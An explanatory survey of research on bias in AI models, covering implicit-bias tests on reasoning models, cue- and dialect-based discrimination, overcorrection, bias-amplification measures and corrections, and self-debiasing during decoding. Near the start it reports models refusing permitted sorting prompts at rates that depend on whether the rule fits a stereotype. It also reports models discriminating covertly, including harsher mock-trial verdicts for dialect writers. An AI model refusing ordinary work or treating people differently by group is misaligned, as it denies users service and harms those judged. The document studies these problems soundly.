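Lee and Lai (2025) brought the test closer to the human original by measuring effort. Many newer chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that text can stand in for reaction time. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (a preprint of a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026), they told five such models to sort names by a fixed rule. The rule matched the stereotype in one condition (men with career, women with family) and reversed it in the other.

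OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern in most of the ten tests, though DeepSeek-R1's differences were smaller. For gender and race, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule fitted the stereotype.

The models also differed in what they refused. Claude declined 21% of the prompts, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule fitted the stereotype. o3-mini declined 6%, but 85% of its refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype. Lee and Lai think differences in preference training probably explain this. Almost all the refusals occurred in the tests on race, so if Lee and Lai are right, training meant to prevent offensive answers made o3-mini more willing to pair Black names with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

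The token counts are harder to interpret as a sign of prejudice, because all five models also wrote more when told to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The extra text may show only that a rule is unusual, and writing more text before sorting Steve under "family" harms nobody. The refusals matter more because a user would notice them.

Reasoning may reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word test with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning significantly lowered bias scores for some model families, but not all.

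### Indirect cues

Vedula and colleagues kept BBQ's format, including the "unknown" option, but removed the group names. In their benchmark, ImplicitBBQ, they call people "Person A" and "Person B" and add a detail about each. For example, they describe a person with wrinkles instead of an old man, and a person who prays namaz (the Islamic daily prayer) instead of a Muslim.

To find suitable details, they took 140 candidates from a database of common-sense associations and asked 110 people which group each one brought to mind. They kept the 60 details that people largely agreed on. None of the details meant to suggest race passed, so the benchmark leaves race out. It covers age, gender, region, religion, social class and caste (the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia).

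The table gives results on ambiguous questions for six of the 11 models they tested.

| Model | Accuracy, group named | Accuracy, cue only | Bias score, group named | Bias score, cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 21% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
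| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Across the eight open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, accuracy was at least 93%, so the unfamiliar format did not cause the increase.

The commercial models did much better. GPT-5-mini guessed on more than half of the questions with cues, but dividing its bias score by its error rate suggests that just under 60% of those guesses fitted the stereotype, compared with about three-quarters for Llama. Two of the three commercial models had lower bias scores with cues than with group names. Vedula and colleagues gave these models only 600 questions, so small differences between their scores may be noise.

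Caste was the worst category for the open-weight models, with an average score of 0.60 when cues implied the caste. Several models scored around 0.4 or higher even when the question named it. Gender, the attribute bias researchers have studied most, had among the lowest scores. This fits Ganguli and colleagues' suspicion that training helps most where people have looked for problems. Benchmarks for other societies, such as *PakBBQ* (2025), which adapts BBQ for Pakistan, could draw attention to attributes that American developers overlook.

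Telling the open-weight models in the prompt to be fair cut their average score with cues from 0.31 to 0.13. Adding five worked examples cut it to 0.06, although the caste score was still 0.23. The examples came from the benchmark, so they may mainly have taught the models that "unknown" is often the right answer in this test.

### Dialect

The way people write also reveals their background. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked for adjectives describing the writer. The models associated the texts in African American English with stereotypes more negative than any that psychologists had recorded Americans holding.

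Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to judge hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of the others. Models trained on human feedback described African Americans more favourably when a prompt named the group, but their judgements of the dialect did not improve. This is the most direct evidence that preference training can change what a model says about a group without changing how it treats the group's members.

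Comparing only African American English with standard English doesn't show whether a model is reacting to the dialect's association with Black speakers or to its lower social prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tried to separate these explanations by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both are associated with Black speakers, but Nigerian Standard English has more prestige.

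Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four dialects. They had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, using adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". Across over half a million scored judgements, they found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

Orji argues that any difference must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. That seems right, but a dialect can affect a model in more than one way. Training data contains far less Nigerian Pidgin than standard American English, and text to which a model assigns low probability might get worse ratings whoever speaks that way. The cause makes no difference to a rejected tenant, but a developer needs to know it, because adding more text in the dialect would help with unfamiliarity and might do little about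 prejudice.

### How much the indirect tests matter

Most chatbot users encounter the model's explicit answers. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejects statements such as "women are bad at managing people", and a user who asks about women managers benefits from that regardless of how the model associates words in a list. Some associations are also useful knowledge. Bai and colleagues note that a model with none might not recognise a stereotype, which would make it a poor moderator of abusive comments.

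Indirect tests may not predict decisions either. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether they do, for both language models and people. They found that the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high when GPT-4's word-association score was one point higher. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in sequence in response to a single prompt, so its first answer could have influenced the second. The decisions also closely matched the word lists, as Bai and colleagues point out, and real decisions would not.

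GPT-4 also discriminated less when it was asked about one person at a time than when it had to choose between people. It said yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time when asked about the humanities. The workshop question forces a choice between Julia and Ben, so a chatbot that cannot answer "either" needs some basis for choosing one of them.

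This defence of explicit tests is strongest for ordinary conversation and much weaker when a chatbot reads what other people have written. A landlord who pastes in messages from prospective tenants will rarely mention their race or religion, but the messages may contain dialect or other cues to both. The same is true of CVs that language models screen for employers. For these uses, neither a high score on BBQ nor a low score on a word-association test is much reassurance. A developer would learn more by changing the dialect or other cues in real applications and checking whether the decisions change.

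### Overcorrection

Preference training can also overcorrect, as in the law school test. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) summarises a 2024 study of this by Raluca Alexandra Fulgu and Valerio Capraro. They gave three OpenAI models short, childlike sentences, some about dolls and others about superheroes or football, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. The index below is 0 if the model always chose the stereotypical gender and 1 if it always chose the opposite one.

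| Sentences | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically feminine | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| Stereotypically masculine | 0.535 | 0.312 | 0.250 |

The models often attributed sentences about football to a girl but almost never attributed sentences about dolls to a boy. Fulgu and Capraro explain this as a result of fine-tuning for inclusivity. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes cited "diversity", but a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of the cause. All three models had already been fine-tuned this way, so comparing them cannot show that the fine-tuning created the asymmetry. Girls who like football are probably also more common than boys who like dolls, so even accurate guesses would probably be somewhat asymmetric. GPT-4o still attributed about three-quarters of the masculine sentences to a boy.

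Their results on moral dilemmas are harder to explain away. GPT-4 rated how much it agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, that certain acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Abusing a woman scored 1.00 in every run, while abusing a man averaged 4.20. The ratings for torturing a woman (4.25) and torturing a man (4.74) did not differ significantly. GPT-4 therefore rated torturing a woman as more acceptable than abusing her, although it ranked torture as the worse act when the question didn't mention gender. One plausible explanation is that training had taught the model to reject phrases about abusing women without teaching it a consistent principle for doing so.

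It is unclear whether current models still do this. The asymmetry in the writing test shrank with each successive OpenAI model, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Fulgu and Capraro tested the dilemmas only on GPT-4.

Vedula and colleagues report newer evidence of overcorrection from BBQ's clear questions, where an overcorrected model would choose the anti-stereotypical answer even when the text contradicts it. On questions that name a region, Mistral-7B scored −0.64 and Llama-3.3-70B scored −0.50. These scores probably exaggerate the problem. If stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers were correct equally often, a score of −0.50 would mean that Llama got at least a quarter of the region questions wrong. But Llama averaged 97% across the six categories, so its error rate in any one of them could be at most about a fifth. The region questions they selected may have had more anti-stereotypical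 than stereotypical correct answers.

The three commercial models scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the clear questions. These averages show no general overcorrection, though opposite errors in different categories could cancel out. A multiple-choice test would also miss the kind of inconsistency that GPT-4 showed in the dilemmas.

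## Constraining predictions to match the training data: Zhao et al. (2017)

Preference training works on one answer at a time, but some biases appear only across many outputs. A model that labels one photo "woman cooking" may well be right, but if it gives women 84% of its cooking labels when they are 67% of the cooks in its training data, it has made an existing imbalance worse. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured this bias amplification in two image-labelling models and proposed a correction at the output stage. The correction adjusts the labels that the trained model gives to a batch of images and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

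### The two labelling tasks

One task uses imSitu, a collection of photos labelled with who does what. For a photo of someone at a stove, the labels might be "cooking" for the activity, "woman" for the agent (the person doing it) and "spatula" for the tool. NLP researchers have long labelled sentences in the same way, which they call semantic role labelling. Zhao and colleagues dropped activities people do not usually perform, such as "wagging", which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images.

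In the other task, the model lists the objects in everyday photos from the MS-COCO dataset. COCO has no gender labels, so the researchers derived them from each photo's five human-written captions. They dropped photos whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept 66 objects that often appear with people. In both datasets, gender means "man" or "woman" as an annotator perceived it.

Both models are conditional random fields, which score combinations of labels instead of each label alone. Detecting a spatula can therefore raise the score for "cooking". This helps when a photo is unclear, but it also lets the model treat "cooking" as evidence that the person is a woman.

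### Measuring amplification

The bias score of an activity or object o towards a gender g is that gender's share of the cases:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) counts how often o and g occur together, and the sum runs over both genders. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions, b̃, minus the score in the training labels, b*. To get a single number, Zhao and colleagues add up the amplification for the gender that each activity or object leans towards, then divide by the number of activities or objects, |O|:

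Mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)], for pairs with b*(o, g) > 1/2

Cooking leans towards women, so its amplification is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17.

| Cooking images in imSitu | Men | Women | Women per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 33% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Model's predictions | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |
| After the correction | 20% | 80% | 4.0 |

The correction recovered four of the 17 percentage points that men had lost.

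Other activities changed as much or more. Men were 40% of the people "serving" in the training labels but 12% in the predictions, and their share of those "tuning" something rose from 88% to 100%. On development images, which the models had not seen in training, mean amplification was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO. For activities and objects that already had a bias score of at least 0.7 towards one gender, it was 0.072 and 0.081 respectively.

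### How the correction works

For each activity, Zhao and colleagues require men's share of the predictions to stay close to their share of the training labels:

b* − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b* + γ

Zhao et al. set the margin γ to 0.05, so men must make up between 28% and 38% of the predicted cooks. This is a corpus-level constraint because it can't be checked on a single image. The model must find the labels with the highest total score across all the images while satisfying every such constraint. With thousands of images, trying every combination of labels is impossible.

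Lagrangian relaxation, a standard method in optimisation, gets round this by replacing each constraint with a price for breaking it:

L = Σ f(yⁱ, i) − Σ λⱼ vⱼ

The first sum adds up the model's scores f for the labels yⁱ of each image i. In the second sum, vⱼ is the amount by which the labels break constraint j, and the multiplier λⱼ is the price. The algorithm searches for the right prices:

1. Set every λ to zero.
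2. Label each image with the combination that scores highest once the prices are included.
3. Update each price: λ ← max(0, λ + ηv), with a step size η of 0.1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every constraint holds, or for 100 rounds.

With the prices fixed, step 2 handles one image at a time, so developers can reuse the model's ordinary labelling procedure.

Suppose a batch has ten cooking images and the model labels two of the cooks as men. For the lower limit of 28%, the violation is

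v = 0.28 × (men + women) − men = 0.28 × 10 − 2 = 0.8

and the multiplier rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per update. The price adds 0.72λ to the score for "man cooking" and takes 0.28λ from the score for "woman cooking", so it moves the difference between them by exactly λ. In one image "woman" leads by 0.2, and in the other seven labelled "woman" it leads by more.

| Updates | λ | Leading label in the closest image | Men among the ten |
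|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Woman, by 0.20 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.08 | Woman, by 0.12 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.16 | Woman, by 0.04 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.24 | Man, by 0.04 | 3 |

Men now make up 30% of the cooks, and the constraint holds.

The label flipped because it was the model's least certain prediction, not because anything showed that the cook was a man. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a lead of 0.2 means the model gave "woman" a probability of about 55% and "man" 45%. Suppose three of the ten cooks are men, and the model has labeled one of them a woman. If his label is the one that flips, the correction fixes the only error. If the model gave "woman" a high probability for him, the correction leaves his label wrong and relabels a woman as a man. Either way, 30% of the cooks are labeled as men, but in the second case the number of errors rises from one to two.

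The algorithm can also reach the ratio without changing anyone's predicted gender. It lowers the score of "woman cooking", so a photo with that label might be relabeled "woman baking".

All-or-nothing labels also make the search unstable. If the loop in the example continues because another activity still breaks its constraint, v for cooking is 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, and λ falls by 0.02 per update. After three updates λ is 0.18, and the image's label flips back to "woman". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying every constraint is hard in practice, and cooking finished at 20%, short of the required 28%.

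### What the correction achieved

| Test images | imSitu, before | imSitu, after | COCO, before | COCO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Constraints violated | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The correction removed 40.5% of the amplification on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, and accuracy hardly changed. For imSitu, accuracy is the share of roles that the model fills correctly after choosing the right verb, and for COCO it is average precision across objects. Gender is at most one of many labels in these measures, so accuracy would barely fall even if most of the flipped gender labels were wrong. Nearly half of the 212 verbs were still outside the margin after the correction.

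The method was least effective for activities with only a mild imbalance in training. Zhao and colleagues think the bias in these cases comes from the images themselves. The algorithm adjusts the scores for every cooking photo by the same amount, whatever the photo shows, so it cannot correct for a misleading background.

*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) applied the correction to a newer type of neural network, with much less favourable results. On imSitu, amplification went from 0.025 to −0.014, but precision fell from 67.1% to 54.7%. On COCO, the uncorrected network had almost no amplification (−0.006), and the correction raised it to 0.038. The test used the settings from the 2017 paper and a different selection of verbs and objects, so better tuning might have helped. Still, developers cannot assume that the correction will have almost no downside on other models.

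### Constraining probabilities instead of labels

Part of the problem may come from requiring the model to output a single answer, as when decoding always picks the more likely pronoun. If a model gives "woman" a probability of 67% in every cooking image, its probabilities match the training data, but it labels every cook a woman.

*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) measured bias amplification on imSitu both by counting the model's top choices and by adding up its probabilities. Amplification was 0.097 in the top choices and 0.032 in the probabilities. Forcing the model to pick one answer therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the amplification, but the probabilities also amplified the bias.

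To correct them, Jia and colleagues used posterior regularisation, which looks for the probability distribution closest to the model's own that satisfies the constraints:

q* = argmin KL(q ‖ p), for q in Q

- p is the model's distribution over all possible labels.
- Q is the set of distributions in which men's share of every activity is within the margin.
- KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

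The solution has a simple form:

q*(y) = p(y) exp(−λ · φ(y)) / Z

φ(y) measures how far the labels y push each constraint towards violation, λ again holds one multiplier per constraint, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an activity with too few men, the formula multiplies the odds of "man" by the same factor in every image. With λ = 0.5, the factor is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a cook's predicted probability of being a man was 45%, it rises to 57%, while a probability of 5% rises only to 8%. Uncertain predictions change most, as they do under the 2017 method, but here probabilities can move by small amounts, which makes the constraints easier to satisfy.

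| imSitu | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification in the probabilities | 0.032 | −0.005 |
| Constraints violated by the probabilities | 109 | 5 |
| Amplification in the top choices | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 23.1% |

Amplification in the probabilities nearly disappeared. In the top choices it fell by 30.9%, to 0.067, which is about what one would expect if forced choices cause the remaining amplification. A system that can report "67% likely to be a woman" would avoid the amplification from forced choices, but a system that has to write a caption would avoid it only by sometimes picking the less likely word or by not stating a gender.

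### Why models amplify bias

The probabilities themselves were skewed, even though training is supposed to make them fit the data. Forced choices do not explain this skew, and Jia and colleagues suspect that overconfidence does. As their model began to overfit, or learn its training examples too closely, its probabilities moved towards 0 and 1. The researchers did not test whether this caused the amplification.

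In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments on the causes of amplification. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, and varied how strongly the groups were linked to the labels. The evidence for overconfidence as a cause was mixed. In large models, amplification and overconfidence rose together, but in small ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

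A better predictor of amplification was whether the group was easier to recognise than the correct label. Inversion is easy to recognise, so the models relied on it first and amplified the bias strongly early in training. As they learned to recognise the objects, amplification declined. When Hall and colleagues had the model predict inversion and used the objects as the groups, early training weakened the bias instead. If this carries over to photos of people, a model will use gender to predict the activity when gender is easier to recognise.

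These results suggest that ordinary tuning can reduce amplification. Models with too few or too many parameters amplified more. Once the training set was large enough, adding more data helped. However, the settings that minimise amplification may not be the most accurate. The weight decay (a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small) that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the highest accuracy. Developers also need to know each example's group to tune this way. The study covered only two-way image classification, so its lessons for language models are tentative.

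### Objections to the 2017 measure

All the results so far depend on the measure of amplification. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found three faults in this measure.

The amplification measure counts only the gender that each label leans towards, which gives uneven results. Suppose 40 of 50 women and ten of 50 men are painting, and two models each make ten mistakes, all in the direction of the stereotype. The first model labels all the women correctly but misses the ten men who paint, so women's share of the painters rises from 80% to 100%, an amplification of 0.20. The second labels all the men correctly but wrongly labels the other ten women as painting, so women's share rises only to 83%, an amplification of 0.03.

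The measure also does not adjust for how common each gender is overall. Men are 56% of the people shown with ovens in COCO, so ovens count as a male object. But men are about 71% of the people in the dataset, so they are underrepresented among people shown with ovens. The model reduced their share of this group by a further ten percentage points. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but it counted as a reduction in bias under the measure.

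Finally, the measure does not show which prediction went wrong. Zhao and colleagues listed keyboards among the technology-related objects whose male bias grew, and men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. The fault lay mainly in the gender prediction. When an image contained a keyboard, the model labelled the person a man 78% of the time, compared with 70% in the true labels. It did not predict too many keyboards in images of men, finding them in only 0.20% of those images when 0.32% contained one. Collecting more pictures of women with keyboards would therefore help, but improving the object detector would not.

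Wang and Russakovsky then found a much simpler correction for COCO. The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men when 71.2% were. They moved the cut-off for answering "man" until the overall share of men was right, and amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 algorithm, with its 66 separate ratios, had reduced it only to 0.021.

Rough arithmetic shows why this worked. About 87% of the objects lean towards men in the training data. If the surplus of 4.4 percentage points were spread evenly over all the objects, it would add 0.044 to the amplification of those and subtract as much from the other 13%:

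0.044 × (0.87 − 0.13) ≈ 0.033

So most of the amplification on COCO could have come from one badly set cut-off, and little of it from stereotypes about particular objects. Moving the cut-off is also a corpus-level constraint, but it constrains only one ratio. The 0.001 figure has the same weaknesses as the old measure. For example, increases for some objects can cancel decreases for others. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the test on imSitu, where a single cut-off may achieve less. A developer should still check the overall share of each gender before trying anything more complicated.

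### Directional measures

Wang and Russakovsky replaced the old measure with a pair of numbers, one for each direction of influence. Both have the form

Directional amplification = average of s × Δ over all pairs of a gender and an object

where s is +1 if the two occur together more often than chance would predict and −1 if less often. The difference Δ depends on the direction:

- **Gender to object:** Δ = P(model predicts the object | true gender) − P(object is present | true gender)
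- **Object to gender:** Δ = P(model predicts the gender | true object) − P(true gender | true object)

They checked the measure by masking the people in COCO photos. When the people are hidden, a model should rely less on gender to predict the objects and more on the objects to predict gender. Between the original photos and fully masked ones, the gender-to-object score fell from 0.001 to −0.005, and the object-to-gender score rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The 2017 measure gave a single score, which rose from 0.010 to 0.019.

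Object-to-gender bias can arise only if the system predicts gender. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few systems need to, and that a captioning program could write "person" instead.

Later measures are meant to cover cases that this one misses. Wang and colleagues' earlier experiment had shown that a model can amplify bias even when its training labels are balanced. A measure based on label imbalances is zero for such data. Some labels are also balanced individually but not in combination, and some combinations are skewed in the opposite direction from their individual labels. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but unloading indoors appears more often with women, who are often shown with laundry or dishes. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang therefore count combinations of labels. They also use absolute values so that opposite changes cannot cancel out, but as a result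 their measure cannot distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, measure how easily a second model can predict one thing from another. For the gender-to-object direction, they train one predictor to guess the true objects from a person's gender and another to guess the model's predicted objects. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are the accuracies of these two predictors, then

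DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum makes a given increase count for more when the data started with little bias. Tokas and colleagues compare the measures as follows.

| Measure | Works on balanced data | Separates the two directions | Tells increases from decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, from predicting gender | Yes | No | Yes |
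| Wang and Russakovsky | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao, Andrews and Xiang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tokas and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The criteria come from the paper that proposed the last measure, and the paper acknowledges a case where its measure does worse. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, the hiring rate is 25% for both. The measure still treats this data as biased because the four groups (men and women, hired and rejected) differ in size, so it may understate the bias a model adds. The paper recommends Wang and Russakovsky's measure for hiring data. Wang and Russakovsky's measure also gives a result for each pair, such as women and cooking, while the paper's own measure gives only a total.

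All of these measures use only the gender and object words in a caption, so they miss the rest of its meaning. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, adapted the approach to whole captions and tested 13 captioning models. Compared with human-written captions, all 13 showed less gender-to-object bias, but eight showed more object-to-gender bias. They also examined Equalizer, an existing method for improving gendered word choice in captions. On a scale from −100 to 100, it lowered one model's object-to-gender score slightly, from 27.4 to 25.5, while the gender-to-object score rose from −43.7 to −8.9. Measuring only object-to-gender bias, which Equalizer was meant to fix, would have missed the larger change.

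Other researchers have adapted the idea to cases where training and test data differ. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a measure that uses only test data and gives extra weight to rare combinations of groups and labels.

Amplification also matters when models judge people's writing. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies automated grading of students who are still learning English. The paper measures amplification by subtracting the grade gap between learners and other students in the labelled data from the same gap in the model's grades. Amplification arises when the model wrongly gives high marks to other students more often than to learners, and wrongly withholds them from learners more often than from other students.

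However, large language models do not always exaggerate. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the effects of protected attributes in several models with those in real-world data. Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of the effects were stronger than in reality, while others were weaker or had the opposite sign. A correction aimed only at amplification would miss the effects whose sign was reversed.

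### Is the training data the right target?

The case for matching the training data is strongest when every example has a known correct answer. A model that labels every photo correctly does not amplify bias, so this target does not conflict with accuracy, whereas demographic parity can.

But a model that meets the target perfectly still reproduces the bias in its data. Even if the 2017 method had satisfied every constraint, women would still have made up between 62% and 72% of the cooks. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also criticizes the method for depending heavily on the gender balance of the underlying data. The problem is worse when the labels record past decisions about people. Hall and colleagues point out that if one group received the better outcome more often in the training data, a model with zero amplification must repeat that pattern.

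Wang and Russakovsky give the real example of COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. It showed almost no amplification between the two racial groups they compared, but at every realistic cut-off, the groups differed widely in how often it classed people who did not reoffend as high-risk.

Many language tasks have no correct answer to match, so someone has to choose the target. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about different occupations, then scored the same outputs against three targets.

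| Target | Occupation-to-gender amplification |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally likely | 0.137 |
| Frequencies in English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US employment statistics | −0.125 |

Whether the model amplifies or reduces bias depends on the target. The right target depends on what the system is for, so it cannot be determined from the statistics.

Even with a suitable target, the 2017 method needs a large batch of predictions from a population like the one in the training data. Zhao and colleagues ran it on whole test sets. A program that labels photos one by one as users upload them has no such batch. Its developer could calculate the multipliers on past photos and reuse those values, but the ratios might not hold for new photos. If the new photos come from restaurant kitchens where most of the cooks are men, the constraint would push the model to relabel some of the men as women.

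Correcting a batch also makes each person's label depend on who else is in the batch. In the toy example, a photo's label changed from "woman" to "man" because the model had labelled too few of the other cooks as men. That is tolerable in a photo archive but would be hard to justify to a job applicant, and the law may limit adjusting decisions by group.

A developer could also replace the training ratio with another target, such as 50%. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set that target for a version of GPT-2 that generates short biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women. They looked for the distribution closest to the model's own in which half the biographies would be about women. Because they couldn't sample from that distribution directly, they fine-tuned the model to approximate it, which makes this a training-stage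 method. The share of biographies about women rose to about 36%, well short of the target.

The exact solution would make every biography of a woman about 12.5 times as likely relative to every biography of a man (0.926/0.074 ≈ 12.5). Because the factor is the same for all of them, the mix of women's biographies would not change. If the model had mostly written about women as actresses and singers, it would write more biographies of women, but still mostly as actresses and singers.

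## Changing word choice during generation: self-debiasing and translation

The 2017 correction needs a whole batch of predictions before it can start. A system that writes text chooses its words one at a time, so developers can also adjust each choice as the system makes it. This requires no retraining, and they can switch it off for tasks that need the original behaviour.

### How decoding picks a word

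Suppose a language model has to continue "The women in the office mostly" and only four words can follow. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| work | 40% |
| gossip | 30% |
| agree | 20% |
| lead | 10% |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, which here is "work". Sampling picks a word at random in proportion to its probability, so about three in ten continuations would describe the women as gossiping. Either way, the model adds the chosen word to the text and calculates new probabilities for the next word.

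### Self-debiasing step by step

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, proposed finding the biased words by asking the model for them:

1. Give the model the text and record the probability of each next word.
2. Put an invitation to be biased in front of the same text, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:", and record the probabilities again.
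3. Subtract the second set from the first. A negative result marks a word that the invitation made more likely.
4. Scale those words down, leave the rest alone, and adjust the total back to 100%.
5. Pick a word by the usual decoding method and start again.

With x for the text, w for a candidate word and b(x) for the text with the invitation in front, the difference is

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | b(x))

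and the new probability is

p̃(w) = α(w) × p(w | x) / Z

where α(w) = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0, and α(w) = e^(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 10, the table becomes:

| Next word | Normal | With the invitation | Δ | α | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | 40% | 25% | +0.15 | 1 | 54% |
| gossip | 30% | 50% | −0.20 | 0.14 | 5% |
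| agree | 20% | 15% | +0.05 | 1 | 27% |
| lead | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 | 14% |

"Gossip" nearly disappears, while "work" is still exactly twice as likely as "agree".

Self-debiasing asks the model for biased text instead of asking it to avoid bias. Schick and colleagues reasoned that language models of the time handled negation badly, and that people seldom write "The following text is not racist" unless the text has something to do with race. A direct request would therefore shift the probability of every word, whereas self-debiasing changes only the words that become more likely when the model is asked for biased text.

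The formula is weak in two cases because it uses differences in probability instead of ratios. In the first, a word that is already 98% likely can rise by two points at most. With λ = 10, its α cannot fall below 0.82, which leaves its final probability at almost 98%. This may explain a failure that Schick and colleagues show, in which a prompt quoted a man making a threat and the model repeated "I'm going to kill you" with or without self-debiasing. In the second case, a slur that rises from 0.1% to 1% becomes ten times as likely, but its α is still 0.91. A larger λ helps in both cases but also suppresses more harmless words.

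The method also depends on what the model recognises as bias. To test this, Schick and colleagues showed models a text, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance. Average accuracy was 72.7% for the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 87.3% for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. The correct answers were taken from Perspective API, so the test covered only the kinds of bias that Perspective scores.

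### What self-debiasing achieved in 2021

RealToxicityPrompts, published by Samuel Gehman and colleagues in 2020, is a collection of text openings for testing how easily a model produces abusive text. Schick and colleagues had the largest GPT-2 continue each of the 1,225 hardest openings for 20 tokens. Perspective scored the continuations on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexual content, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles, so lower is better.

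| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic | Identity attack | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.1% | 18.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 13.0% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 6.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Ban on 403 words | 44.5% | 14.3% | 27.2% | – |
| Extra training on inoffensive text | 51.5% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 18.8 |

The 403 words are C4's blocklist, applied here to the model's output instead of the training pages. The blocklist worked about as well as mild self-debiasing, but it prevents the model from ever writing "sex" and does not block insults made of ordinary words. Combining the two methods lowered the average to 22.2%.

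Crowd workers who read continuations of 100 of the prompts also found that self-debiasing reduced toxicity. They judged 39.0% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 19.7% of the self-debiased ones (λ = 100), while Perspective's figures for the same texts were higher, at 69.0% and 31.0%. They also found the self-debiased text slightly more fluent, despite its worse perplexity.

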